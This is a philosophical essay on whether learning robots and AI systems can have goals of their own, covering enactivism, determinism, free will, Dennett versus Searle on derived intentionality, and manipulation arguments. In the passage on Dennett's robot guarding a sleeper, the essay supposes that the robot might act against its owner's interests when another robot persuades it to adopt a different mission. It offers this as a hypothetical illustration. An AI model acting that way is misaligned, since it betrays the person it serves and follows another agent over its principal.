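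- **Termination.** Success must lead on to something else, and failure must have consequences. The agent may adjust its method, try a different one, or give up and turn to another goal. Repeating the same movement forever, like a broken washing machine, does not count.

The last condition only makes sense if goals are connected. Barandiaran and Rama describe a party guest who wants ginger ale in a particular glass. He finds none in the refrigerator or the pantry, tries a shop, and gets some from a café. Then he goes back to look for the glass. After each failure, he tries another way to achieve the same larger goal. The larger goals serve still larger ones, and the highest is to maintain the agent's whole way of behaving.

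A well-designed robot could pass most of these tests. When the battery packs became useless, the robot that went to the weak socket found another way to get power, and a delivery robot can drive around a fallen box. Barandiaran and Rama would reply that the robot is indifferent to the result. If it stops after finishing a job, it may just have reached the end of its instructions, and recording that the job failed may change only a label. In their view, people typically assign an artefact's goals from outside, and a genuine goal must be connected to the agent's own precarious self-maintenance. This connection separates the guest from the robot much more than flexible behaviour does.

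### Why the present and not the past?

In selected-effects theories, such as the one Butlin uses, the standard of success comes from what past selection or learning favoured. Barandiaran and Rama base it on the system's present organisation instead. On their view, a heart should pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body rely on it, and they in turn keep the heart alive. The body's present needs also determine how fast the heart should pump, so a heart too weak to meet them is failing, regardless of what past selection favoured.

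Barandiaran and Rama give two main reasons for the change. They point to criticisms that philosophers of biology have made of both selected-effects theories and the picture of evolution behind them, but do not argue for those criticisms themselves. They also want a standard that comes from the organism as it is now.

This handles some cases that are difficult for historical theories. The swampman, who formed by chance and has no past, would need water as soon as he existed, so he could have the goal of drinking. The leaking gas hose, which persists because its fumes overcome anyone who tries to fix it, would not count as having a goal, because the leak is not part of a larger system that depends on it.

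But the past seems to explain some goals better. Barandiaran and Rama themselves mention a migratory bird that flies to a breeding ground that climate change has ruined. They say the site still guides the bird's behaviour. Flying there no longer does the bird any good, so the obvious reason it goes there is that the site used to be useful. Similarly, fighting a rival does little to keep a stag alive, but Desmond and Huneman explain that stags want mates because stags that did not compete for them failed to pass on their genes.

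### Goals that shorten life

People also pursue goals that put their survival at risk. A hunger striker refuses food for a cause, and a smoker goes out in the rain for a cigarette. These goals are still their own, so a person's own goals don't all have to help keep the body alive.

Barandiaran and Rama can avoid this conclusion because they think an agent maintains more than its body. People also have a large set of habits, skills and commitments that support one another, which Barandiaran and Rama call a behavioural identity. The man at the party wants his ginger ale partly because it makes him feel nostalgic and at ease with others. A hunger striker may likewise be preserving her identity as a campaigner even though she is harming her health.

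The reply works only if an aim could fail to count as maintaining an identity. If every persistent aim belongs to the identity by definition, the theory no longer explains why some goals are a person's own. Someone who wants to give up their whole way of life is a harder case. Barandiaran and Rama could say that this wish grows out of other parts of the person's identity, but then a person's own goal may be to destroy the organisation that is supposed to make it theirs.

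### Could someone build a self-maintaining robot?

The enactive view does not rule out a machine with intrinsic goals in principle, but the machine would have to do more than recharge itself. The warehouse robot's frame and motors would last in a cupboard even if the robot did nothing, and so would a language model's weights on a disk. A better candidate would be a machine whose parts constantly decay, so that it has to make new ones to keep existing.

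Froese and Ziemke's first design principle is that a system must be able to generate its own identity. The second is that it must actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay within the limits of what it can survive. They think engineers who follow the first principle would have to create conditions in which an agent forms itself, a task they call the "hard problem" of enactive AI. In their view, engineers could not assemble the agent or evolve it with an evolutionary algorithm, because such an algorithm needs ready-made individuals to select from.

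Their ban on direct design is hard to reconcile with the rest of their theory. They say we can recognise a living system by what kind of system it is, not by where it came from. Suppose a chemist assembled a cell molecule by molecule, and it fed and repaired itself like any other. It would have the same organisation as a natural cell, so by their own standard it should have the same goals. If a designer can build a cell with its own goals, it is hard to see why nobody could build a system with its own goals from other materials.

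Such a machine might still be useful to its owner. A farmer keeps a horse to pull a cart, but the horse eats for its own sake. A self-maintaining robot could have an original goal of repairing itself and a derived goal of moving boxes. But people disagree about whether a computer simulation of a self-maintaining system would maintain itself or only model self-maintenance, as a simulated storm models rain.

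### Habits that maintain themselves

A learning system might be able to maintain itself without a fragile body. Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a riverbed. Water flows where the bed is deepest and deepens it further, just as each repetition of a habit makes the next one more likely.

A calculation shows how this could work in a machine. Suppose a habit loses a tenth of its strength every day and gains 1 on each day the machine performs it. Daily use keeps the habit at a strength of 10, where the loss and the gain cancel out. After ten days without use, its strength falls to about 3.5. If the machine is also more likely to perform stronger habits, the habit's strength helps bring about the use that maintains it.

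An engineer could program this in a few lines, which seems too little to give a machine a goal of its own. Barandiaran and Rama agree that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. They require a web of habits that depend on one another, so that losing one can threaten others. A robot might have such a web if its skills faded without practice and each skill gave it opportunities to use the others. But they do not say how large the web must be. They also describe it as depending on a living body, so it is unclear whether such a robot would have goals of its own.

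The proposal also changes the usual contrast between goals and habits. In the devaluation experiments, a rat that pressed a lever out of habit was not pressing for food. According to Barandiaran and Rama, a raw habit does have a goal, which is to repeat itself, but that goal can conflict with the animal's larger goals. The rat that kept pressing after the food lost its value would be an example.

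### What is left for memory and learning

If the enactive view is right, a history of learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have goals of its own. A cell that never learns can have them, and a robot that learned everything it does may have none. The argument from memory and learning would then fail at step 5, the claim that a goal becomes the system's own because the system acquired it through its history.

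A system would still need memory to detect that it is drifting towards danger, because it has to compare its present condition with a recent one. Learning would also let it respond to warnings, as the animals did when they warmed up before the alcohol arrived. And if what an agent maintains includes a web of habits, its learning has helped to build what its goals serve, so learning may after all be part of what makes those goals its own.

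In Barandiaran and Rama's main example, an agent's memories conflict. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it. After at least three rounds, the experimenter hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A again. The error is more likely after more rounds at A, and less likely if the infant stands up to search instead of sitting. On Barandiaran and Rama's account, the infant wants the toy, but the memory of earlier movements outweighs the short-term memory of where the toy went.

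The infant also behaves as if it has failed. Right after the mistaken search it looks more at the people around it, and some infants then go straight from A to B, according to experimenters who spoke to Barandiaran and Rama. The classic error disappears at about 12 months. Clearfield and colleagues, whom they cite, think the error is a necessary stage, because infants must form stable habits before they can learn to vary them.

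## If training and architecture fix the behaviour, can the goals still be the system's own?

Curiosity, bodily needs and self-sustaining habits all have causes, and in a computer program someone can in principle trace those causes step by step. The determination objection takes this as proof that a trained system has no goals of its own. As an argument, it runs like this:

1. A network's architecture, starting weights, training data, update rule and random seed fix its trained weights.
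2. The trained weights and the inputs fix everything the system does.
3. If outside factors fix everything a system does, none of its goals is its own.
4. Therefore no trained system has goals of its own.

The architecture is how many units the network has and how they connect. The random seed matters because most programs calculate their "random" numbers with a formula that starts from the seed. A simple program might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. With a seed of 7, it always produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on. Programmers call such numbers pseudo-random because they look haphazard but anyone who knows the formula and the seed can work them out.

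The first two premises are close to true for ordinary software. Large training runs don't always repeat exactly, because rounding errors can depend on which processor finishes first, but that timing is just another outside factor. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on premise 3.

Premise 3 is not obviously true. Seed, soil and wind fix a tree's shape, but the shape is still the tree's own. A goal may have to be one's own in a stricter sense than a shape does, but a goal is original because it is independent of other people's purposes, and premise 3 doesn't mention purposes. The swampman forms by chance and has no maker. If he wants water, outside causes have completely fixed that want, yet it could serve nobody else's purpose.

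### Four claims about a trained network

Premise 3 may seem more plausible than it is because people confuse four claims about a system's behaviour: that earlier causes fix it, that someone can predict it, that someone explicitly wrote it, and that someone intended it.

Suppose the engineer wants the warehouse robot to brake for people. He gives it a network with a single unit, a sensor for warmth and a sensor for movement. The unit calculates

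score = *a* × warm + *b* × moving

where "warm" and "moving" are each 1 or 0, and the robot brakes if the score is above 1. The program draws the starting weights from the seed. In training the robot meets only people, who are warm and moving, and boxes, which are neither. Whenever it fails to brake for a person, the update rule adds 0.5 to both weights. Boxes always score 0, so the robot never brakes for them.

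| Seed | Starting weights (*a*, *b*) | Trained weights (*a*, *b*) | Person | Radiator (warm, still) | Rolling trolley (cold, moving) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, −0.6 | 1.2, −0.1 | brakes | brakes | drives on |
| B | −0.6, 0.7 | −0.1, 1.2 | brakes | drives on | brakes |
| C | 0.1, 0 | 0.6, 0.5 | brakes | drives on | drives on |

All three robots need only one correction to pass their training. A given seed always produces the same robot, so the first claim is true. But the engineer never wrote a rule about radiators, and he didn't intend robot A to brake for them. Someone who has read the whole program but doesn't know the seed can't predict which robot it will produce.

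How well someone can predict a system's behaviour depends on what they know and how much they can calculate. If they know the random seed, they can work out a simple case on paper. For a network with billions of weights, there may be no quicker way to predict the behaviour than to train a copy and observe it.

*How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables* describes projective-simulation agents as making their "own decisions", meaning that nobody pre-programmed them to take particular actions in given circumstances. By that standard, robot A's braking for radiators is its own decision, even though the seed fixed it. This is a reasonable use of the phrase, but it rules out only the third claim. The determination objection rests on the first claim alone, and anyone who raises it has to explain why that claim is enough.

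### The parity reply

Genes, upbringing and circumstances also shape what people want, and nobody chooses their genes or their childhood. If such causes fix everything a person does, premise 3 implies that people have no goals of their own either.

Defenders of learned goals usually conclude that premise 3 is false. People plainly do have goals of their own, so a goal can be someone's own even if it has outside causes. This answers the objection but doesn't show that Robot A has goals of its own. It may have no goal at all, and there could be other reasons to treat people and robots differently. For example, no engineer designed people to do a job.

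The reply can also support the opposite conclusion, that neither people nor machines have goals of their own. *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism* (Müller and Briegel, 2018) notes that Derk Pereboom has argued for a similar view of freedom, that there is none whether or not the world is deterministic. This position is consistent when applied to goals, but a man who eats because he is hungry differs from a man who eats because his boss has ordered him to test the canteen food. Someone who says that neither has a goal of his own still needs a way to describe the difference.

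Briegel has suggested a third combination. Brembs (2013), in *Flashback*, quotes his remark that even if human freedom were an illusion, people could in principle still build free robots. The idea is that engineers could put quantum randomness into a machine whether or not it plays a part in human brains. That would also be a way to reject the first two premises, since outside factors would no longer fix everything the machine does.

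### Van Inwagen's consequence argument

Determinism is the claim that, at any time, only one future is possible. Philosophers often add that the past and the laws of nature together settle which one. In 1983 Peter van Inwagen argued that if determinism is true, nobody has any choice about what they do. People's actions would follow from the laws of nature and events that happened before they were born. Nobody has a choice about those laws or events, so nobody has a choice about what follows from them.

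Van Inwagen also gave a formal version. Let N*p* mean that *p* is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it. His rule Beta is:

from N*p* and N(if *p* then *q*), infer N*q*.

The argument applies Beta first to the remote past and then to the laws. But together with the harmless rule that nobody has a choice about logical truths, Beta implies that if nobody has a choice about *p* and nobody has a choice about *q*, then nobody has a choice about whether both are true. This can be false. Suppose a coin stayed in Anna's pocket all day. She had no choice about the fact that it didn't land heads, because even if she had tossed it, she couldn't have made it land heads. The same goes for tails. But she did have a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, because she could have tossed it.

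Van Inwagen later revised the argument. Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, argues that the new version is logically valid, unlike the original. If he is right, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

### What compatibilists answer

Compatibilists think that people could act freely in a deterministic world. Some of them reply to their critics that a free person in such a world is able to break a law of nature. David Lewis defended a mild version of this reply. On his view, if Anna had tossed a coin, the past or the laws would have had to be slightly different. She was still able to toss it, but this doesn't mean that tossing it would have caused the difference. Nelson, in *Breakin’ the Law*, thinks that the law-breaking reply is adequate against the consequence argument but fails against the strongest reason for worrying about determinism, which is that determinism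 robs people of control.

An older answer is that "she could have done otherwise" just means she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to. But a man might be too terrified of dogs to be able to want to stroke one, and this definition would still count him as able to stroke it if he would do so if he wanted to.

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt questioned whether freedom requires alternatives. In a typical version of his example, a scientist has secretly put a device in a voter's brain that will make her vote for candidate A if she is about to vote for candidate B. She votes for A for her own reasons, so the device does nothing. She could not have voted for B, but the vote still seems to be her own.

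John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built an account of responsibility on this idea. They ask whether the mechanism behind an action responds to reasons and belongs to the agent. Räz notes that, in their view, ownership of control depends essentially on history. Fischer says that moral responsibility should not be "hanging on a thread", dependent on what physicists conclude about determinism. The robot that went to the weak socket as soon as it found that battery packs were useless was responsive to reasons in at least a crude way, and it could have been so in a deterministic world.

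Dennett has applied compatibilism to machines. According to Räz, Dennett holds that an artificial agent can acquire its own reasons for acting in a deterministic setting, and that its designers gradually hand control over to it as it learns. Räz himself stays neutral. A computer can run the learning model he uses whether or not the world is deterministic, and he thinks philosophers should examine the link between learning and control separately from determinism.

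### Does having a goal require free will?

The consequence argument is about choice, and a system can have a goal without having chosen it. A thirsty animal in a deterministic world still searches for water, changes course when it finds a stream dry, and fails if it dies on the way. The past may have determined all of this without making the animal any less thirsty.

A goal can be someone's own even if they didn't choose it. Parents don't usually choose to care about their children, and few could stop if they tried, yet keeping their children safe is clearly their own goal. They would lack this choice even in an indeterministic world. If van Inwagen is right, determinism might still mean that nobody deserves praise or blame for pursuing such goals.

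However, some philosophers think determinism threatens more than free will. Helen Steward, whose work Müller and Briegel draw on heavily, argues that being an agent means that some things are up to you, which is impossible if the past has already settled everything. She counts many animals as agents. Butlin says that all and only agents have goals, but he uses "agent" in a weaker sense that requires only a certain kind of learning history, which a deterministic robot can have. His claim therefore can't be combined with Steward's to show that nothing in a deterministic world has a goal. Reaching that conclusion would require showing that goals depend on agency in Steward's stronger sense, and the thirsty animal makes that hard to believe.

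### Making chance one's own

Müller, a philosopher, and Briegel, a physicist, try to show how something can be up to an agent in an indeterministic world. In 2015 they wrote that under determinism they could make no sense of "attributable agency", meaning agency that lets us attribute an event to the agent and not just to its body. In 2018 they officially left the question of determinism open, though they wrote in a footnote that they were "quite convinced" that determinism rules out free agency.

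Müller and Briegel want a notion of agency that also covers animals and doesn't involve moral praise or blame. If a cat sheds hair on the carpet, her owner may brush her or change her diet, but if she sits on the keyboard to get attention, he may try to teach her not to. Only the second response treats her as an agent. On their account, a free agent makes a causal difference, does not respond rigidly, adapts through learning, and acts in ways that make sense for it. They admit that the last condition is hard to specify for artefacts.

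They illustrate the account with a projective-simulation network, in which activity hops at random between remembered episodes until one triggers an action. In their example, a cat sits on the floor beside a sunny desk. She first recalls how warm the desk feels, then either jumps up or recalls her owner paying attention to her there. If she recalls his attention, she then either jumps up or recalls him brushing her off. If she recalls being brushed off, she either walks away or thinks about the warmth again. Each option has a probability of one half.

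| What the cat recalls | Probability | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| warmth | 1/2 | jumps |
| warmth, attention | 1/4 | jumps |
| warmth, attention, brushing off | 1/8 | walks away |
| warmth, attention, brushing off, warmth | 1/16 | jumps |

The cat can go round this loop any number of times. In each round she has a 3/4 chance of jumping, a 1/8 chance of walking away and a 1/8 chance of starting again, so she eventually jumps in 6 cases out of 7. Learning changes these odds. If her owner rejects her so often that the chance of jumping falls to 1/4 at each of the first two memories, and the chance of walking away rises to 3/4 at the third, she will jump only about 51 per cent of the time.

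Müller and Briegel point out that chance can be useful to an agent in simpler ways. For instance, a cockroach is harder to catch if its escape route is unpredictable. But in their model the random hops are the deliberation itself, rather than an addition to a deterministic process, and the cat's past has set their probabilities.

### The replay argument

Van Inwagen also has an argument against freedom in an indeterministic world. He imagines that Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and tells the truth. God then repeatedly returns the universe to its state just before her decision and lets it run again. Alice lies in some of the replays, and the proportion in which she lies settles to some value. Van Inwagen concludes that what she did the first time was a matter of chance, like a coin toss, and so was not up to her.

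In 700 replays of the cat's situation, she would jump about 600 times and walk away about 100 times. Suppose she walked away on the real occasion. According to the replay argument, we can't attribute this to the cat, because it was just one of the less likely results.

Müller and Briegel answer that the figure of 6 in 7 describes the cat only from the outside. On the real occasion, she walked away after recalling being brushed off, and that memory explains why. It doesn't explain why she walked away *rather than* jumped, but they deny that every explanation has to do this. For example, someone who likes both vanilla and chocolate ice cream can explain having vanilla by saying that they like it. Müller and Briegel also say that the replay argument misdescribes the alternatives. When the cat is recalling her owner's attention, the alternative to jumping is to go on thinking, not to walk away.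 And whatever she does, the result changes the odds next time, which doesn't happen with a coin toss.

This does show that the cat's action depends more on the cat than a coin toss would. But van Inwagen could start his replays later, when she recalls the attention. She would then jump in half of them and keep thinking in the rest, and nothing about her determines which. Müller and Briegel accept that no one can explain why one hop happens rather than another. They have divided one large chance event into several small ones that make sense given her past. Whether that is enough depends on whether an agent needs control over each hop.

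Philosophers also disagree about the replay argument, often called the rollback argument. Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, objects that nobody has justified its first premise, that the replays would show certain facts about chances. Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, replies that the thought experiment does support this premise. Müller and Briegel can't use Buchak's objection, because their model gives every hop a definite probability. Cogley (2015), in *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, helps them more by suggesting that choosing differently in some replays need not reduce a person's control.

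Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020), by contrast, argue in *Rolling back the Rollback Argument* that if an agent's options have probabilities that are real features of the world, the agent can't have the kind of control that would stop its free actions being a matter of chance. They are criticising theories of free will, typically ones on which the agent itself causes its choices, but projective simulation with physical randomness also has such probabilities. Müller and Briegel would have to say that the agency they describe needs less control than this.

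On their account, the cat's action is hers because her memories guided it and her experience shaped the links between them. A deterministic cat, though, could have the same memories and links, and could also find another route when one is blocked. *The Disutility of Indeterminism* makes a related objection to Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell, who defend free will in an indeterministic world. It argues that they haven't shown that an open future makes agents any more responsible, and that on their own view randomness must be constrained before control can emerge. In the cat's case, too, memory seems to explain most of what makes the action hers, and chance mainly ensures that she could have acted differently from exactly the same state.

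Briegel and Müller (2025), in *Projective Simulation in Action*, give chance a larger role, presenting quantum indeterminism as a key resource for agency in general. They link it to QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics that gives agents a central place. They claim only that a coherent notion of agency fits into modern science, not that they have settled what human agency rests on. Schmidtke (2025), in *Can a quantum system have agency?*, a notice from Müller's university, asks whether AI agents might have agency under certain conditions. If quantum indeterminism is one of those conditions, a language model that picks its words with pseudo-random numbers would fail, and switching to a quantum random number generator would meet that condition.

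### Would physical randomness change a robot's goals?

Suppose the learning robot at the junction gets its random numbers from single photons, each of which either passes through a half-silvered mirror or bounces off it. The engineer records every number. He then builds an identical robot, puts it in an identical warehouse, and feeds it the recorded numbers. The second robot makes the same turns, collects the same rewards, and develops the same preference for turning left.

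If the photons really are indeterministic, nothing fixed the first robot's turns in advance, whereas the recording and the program fixed all of the second robot's. Yet if the first has the goal of reaching the charging plate, it is hard to see how the second could lack it. They have the same weights, learned from the same successes and failures, and will respond in the same way if the plate stops working. Someone who agrees with Steward could say that only the first robot's journeys are up to it. But that is a claim about control over the journeys, and the second robot could lack that control and still have the goal.

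Physical randomness could affect which goal a robot acquires, but changing the seed would do this equally well, since different seeds produced robots that braked for different things. Physical randomness also doesn't make a goal more independent of the engineer's purposes, since he can train a robot for his own ends as easily with random numbers from a photon source as with numbers from a formula.

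Briegel and Müller concede some of this. In 2015 they wrote that an agent using pseudo-random numbers would behave similarly in most situations, and even that attributable agency might make sense in a deterministic world if the agent had a reliable source of apparent randomness. Briegel had said earlier that nobody needs quantum mechanics to understand projective simulation, although quantum mechanics guarantees that the randomness is real. Brembs, a biologist, says it doesn't matter whether the small disturbances that brains amplify come from quantum events or ordinary thermal noise. One technical reason Briegel and Müller give for preferring physical randomness is that pseudo-random numbers would rule out straightforward quantum versions of the model, which could make deliberation and learning faster.

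The source of the robot's random numbers matters most to someone trying to predict what it will do. A thief who knew the formula, the seed and everything the robot's sensors would pick up could work out which aisle it would take tonight. He couldn't if the numbers came from measuring photons, but the robot would still carry the same boxes for the same owner.

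## Does it matter that a designer chose the training?

Suppose a storm in a scrapyard happens to throw together an exact copy of the warehouse robot, trained network and all. Outside causes fix everything that both robots do, so the determination objection applies equally to both. The designer objection applies only to the one that somebody made:

1. The robot has its goal only because its designer had a purpose and chose the training to serve it.
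2. A goal that a system has only because of someone else's purpose is derived.
3. Therefore the robot's goal is derived.

A designer's choice of training could help cause a system's goal without the goal being derived from what the designer wants. If a couple have a son because they want somebody to take over the farm, his wish for breakfast wouldn't exist without their plan, but it isn't derived from that plan. A thermostat's goal depends on people in a deeper way. If nobody wanted the room at 20 degrees, it is hard to see what would make 20 a success and 23 a failure. The designer objection is therefore strong only if a trained goal is like the thermostat's goal and not like the boy's wish.

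### Original and derived meaning

The philosopher John Searle drew a similar distinction about meaning. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way thoughts, words and pictures are about things. The marks on a shopping list are about milk only because people use them that way, so their intentionality is derived. A thought about milk doesn't need anyone to read it, so its intentionality is intrinsic, or original. In Searle's view, computers have only the derived kind. Applied to goals, this view implies that a chess computer's goal of beating its opponent is derived, like the meaning of the shopping list.

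Dennett illustrates derived intentionality with an American vending machine. The machine goes into a certain internal state when a coin has the weight, size and material of a US quarter. If a worthless metal disc triggers that state, the machine has made a mistake. Suppose somebody then ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same metal stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines respond to both coins in the same way. In Panama, the quarter-balboa is the right coin, and accepting a US quarter is a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what counts as a mistake must depend on what its owners want.

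The fixed-rule robot is much like this machine. If the warehouse sold it to a firm that inspects lamps, driving to the lamp would then count as a success. The learning robot is less obviously like the machine, because it would keep looking for current and learning new routes to it, whatever the new owner wanted.

### The robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett doesn't believe in Searle's kind of original intentionality. In an essay from the mid-1980s, he asks you to imagine that you want to see the year 2401 and can survive that long only by hibernating in a capsule. The capsule needs energy and protection for some 400 years, and you can't count on your descendants to look after it. You could put it in a well-chosen building, but the building couldn't move if someone wanted to run a road through it. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can search for energy and get out of danger.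 Dennett points out that plants and animals use roughly these two strategies.

Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may have to compete with their robots for fuel and water or form alliances with them. It will set itself subsidiary goals, some of which may take a century to achieve. Despite your best efforts, it may even act against your interests, for instance if another robot persuades it to put a different mission first.

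On Searle's view, all the robot's goals are derived, however sophisticated it becomes, because it exists to protect you. Dennett replies that if the robot's origin makes its goals derived, then human goals are derived too. He borrows Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. People can ignore the interests of their genes, just as the robot can end up ignoring yours, but without those interests people would not exist.

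Dennett argues that natural selection favours designs for reasons, as it favoured hearts for pumping blood, even though genes don't want anything and natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. He concludes that if any intentionality is original, it is natural selection's, and that human intentionality is derived from it. He thinks human purposes are real even though they are derived, and that a robot's could be too.

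### Can people's purposes be original if a robot's are not?

When Dennett first brought up the vending machine, the philosopher Jerry Fodor told him it was irrelevant, because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Fodor wanted to explain the meaning of thoughts without appealing to evolution. He proposed that a cow seen in bad light can make someone think "horse" only because horses normally cause that thought, whereas horses would cause it even if cows didn't. The thought therefore means "horse", and the person who has it on seeing a cow is mistaken. Dennett objects that this doesn't explain why the thought means "horse" rather than "horse or something that looks like one".

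Searle's supporters can also appeal to people's introspective knowledge of their own thoughts. But Dennett's robot would monitor its own states and confidently report what they meant, so such reports can't settle the matter on their own.

Dretske took a middle position. He wrote to Dennett that an artefact could in principle acquire original intentionality by learning, but could not have it from the moment of its creation. He later took a stricter view, that nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Dennett replied to the letter, and argued again in 1991, that evolution could play the same role as learning. His example is the cuckoo chick, which rolls the other eggs out of the nest soon after it hatches. There is a good reason for this behaviour, although the chick is unaware of it. Dennett thinks such a reason can belong to the animal itself to a greater or lesser degree, while Dretske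 wanted a sharp line.

A more direct way to resist Dennett is to deny that natural selection has any purposes to pass on. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes Davies, who holds that design requires a designer and that nothing fixes the functions of natural systems. He also quotes William James, who thought that survival counts as an end only to an onlooker. If Davies and James are right, human purposes can't be derived from nature's, because nature has none. But this makes it harder to explain how creatures with purposes arose in a world that had none. Bauer himself believes that nature has standards of success and failure that no mind set, and he sees no prospect of explaining the mind in natural terms without them.

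Dennett's opponents are right about people under the definition of a derived goal used here, because it requires makers or users with purposes, and natural selection has no purposes. His comparison still weakens the designer objection. If a process with no plan can produce a creature with its own goals, anyone who raises the objection has to explain why a maker's plan would stop an identical creature from having them.

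### Professor Plum and the goddess Diana

Philosophers of free will have tested this question on people. Derk Pereboom's version concerns Professor Plum, who decides to kill a person called White in four different stories:

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states with a radio-like device. Just before he thinks about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White.
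2. They programme him early in life instead, so that he later reasons in the same way.
3. Nobody touches his brain, but the selfish community he grows up in gives him the same tendencies.
4. Plum grows up normally in a deterministic world and makes the same decision.

In all four stories, Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom uses an example to show that the button doesn't compel Plum. The decision to kill White requires 15 units of selfishness, and the neuroscientists induce exactly 15. If a good journal had just accepted one of Plum's papers, the decision would have required 16, and he would have let White live.

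Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first story, and that no two neighbouring stories differ in a way that matters. He thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined the decision in every story. So Plum isn't responsible in the fourth story either, and neither is anybody else in a deterministic world.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument uses only one story. Diana, a goddess, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact present state, so she assembles a zygote, a fertilised egg, that will grow into a man called Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks carefully, decides what is best, and brings about the event. The argument runs:

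1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not free or responsible.
2. There is no significant difference between his origin and that of any normal person in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele doesn't accept the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first step.

These arguments can't easily be used to support the designer objection. Both rely on the premise that it makes no difference whether someone planned the outcome. If that premise is true, the designer is irrelevant and only the worry about determinism is left. If it is false, Plum and Ernie differ from ordinary people, and the arguments against compatibilism fail. In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) report a dilemma of this kind from Stephen Kearns.

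Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, attacks the first step by starting from a different story. John and Mary's contraception fails, and thirty years later their son Ernie does whatever Diana's Ernie does. Fischer argues that if people can be responsible in a deterministic world, this Ernie surely can, and that he would be just as responsible if his parents had planned the pregnancy, or even the act. In another version, a robot with no aims implants the zygote. Fischer then replaces the robot with Diana, and can't see how the switch would affect Ernie's responsibility. He admits that someone who starts with Diana's story may reach the opposite verdict, and calls the result a stalemate.

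### Does a person need the right history?

Some compatibilists accept that manipulated people are responsible. Harry Frankfurt held that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is responsible for acting on it, because circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* compares responsibility on this view to weight, which depends only on how a thing is now. Other compatibilists think responsibility also depends on how it came about, like a sunburn, which must be caused by the sun.

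McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, also defends manipulated people's responsibility. He has suggested reading Plum's stories backwards, starting with the ordinary Plum. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, and if neighbouring stories don't differ in any relevant way, that person should be equally open-minded about the Plum with the button. According to De Marco and Cyr, defenders of this reply often mention new parents and religious converts, whose values can change radically without their planning it.

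Mele's story of Sally makes the reply harder to accept. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. One night psychologists erase her values and implant those of Chuck, a killer who deliberately made himself ruthless. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but she finds that it fits her new values, and she kills him. Many people would hold Chuck responsible for his murders but not Sally for hers. In a variation, it is undetermined until the last moment whether the manipulated woman will kill one neighbour, kill another or faint. Nothing determined her choice, yet she still seems not to be responsible, so determinism can't be the whole problem.

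For Mele, the history matters because the psychologists bypassed Sally's ability to control her own values. Fischer and Ravizza require people to make their decision-making their own by taking responsibility for it. They must see that their choices affect the world, accept that others can fairly praise or blame them, and reach these beliefs in an appropriate way, not through brainwashing. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) likewise argues for a positive condition (something of the right kind happened) over a negative one (nothing of the wrong kind happened). The swampman meets the negative condition because nobody has implanted anything in him, but he doesn't meet Fischer and Ravizza's condition because he hasn't taken responsibility for anything.

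Pereboom usually answers history-based views by arguing that a manipulator could arrange the required history too. The case of Diana makes this especially clear, because she finishes her work before Ernie has any abilities that she could bypass.

A third group of philosophers locates the problem in the manipulator. They face the case of Natalie, who is as kind as Sally until an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her in the same way. The main views give these verdicts, assuming a deterministic world:

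| What matters | Sally | Natalie | Ernie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person's present state | responsible | responsible | responsible |
| Whether something bypassed the person's abilities | not responsible | not responsible | like anyone else |
| Whether someone else planned the action | not responsible | responsible | not responsible |
| Whether outside factors determined the action | not responsible | not responsible | not responsible |

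The third row is closest to the designer objection, and Natalie's case is its weak point. Anyone who thinks that she and Sally are equally blameless must explain this without appealing to a manipulator. Xiaofei Liu has argued that such cases favour views that focus on the manipulator, but De Marco replies that they give no reason to switch from a view based on bypassing.

### From responsibility to goals

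In all these stories, the manipulated person does have a goal. Sally wants George dead and makes a plan to kill him. Concluding that the goal isn't her own requires another premise, perhaps that a person doesn't own a goal if its origin means she can't be responsible for acting on it. But if "own" means "original", Natalie is a counterexample to that premise. Her wish to kill is original because it serves nobody else's purposes, even if she deserves little or no blame.

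People who still hesitate to call the wish hers must want more than originality. They may be thinking of autonomy, or self-government. De Marco and Cyr mention Fischer's suggestion that our reactions to manipulated people are really about their autonomy, which he thinks responsibility doesn't require. Ishtiyaque Haji makes a similar idea a separate condition of responsibility. He thinks people must act on values that are authentically theirs, and that a child who was beaten into being sweet doesn't have such values.

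Another way to bridge the gap would be to show that manipulation undermines agency itself. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff argues that when someone directly manipulates Plum, the process that leads to the murder isn't an exercise of Plum's agency. In *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, Turyn (2026) makes the milder claim that the neuroscientists mask Plum's rational abilities, as packing foam can mask a glass's fragility by keeping it from breaking. Neither idea applies easily to an ordinary trained robot. The engineer isn't pressing a button while it acts, and training gave the robot most of its abilities rather than masking ones it already had.

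### Three ways to get a goal

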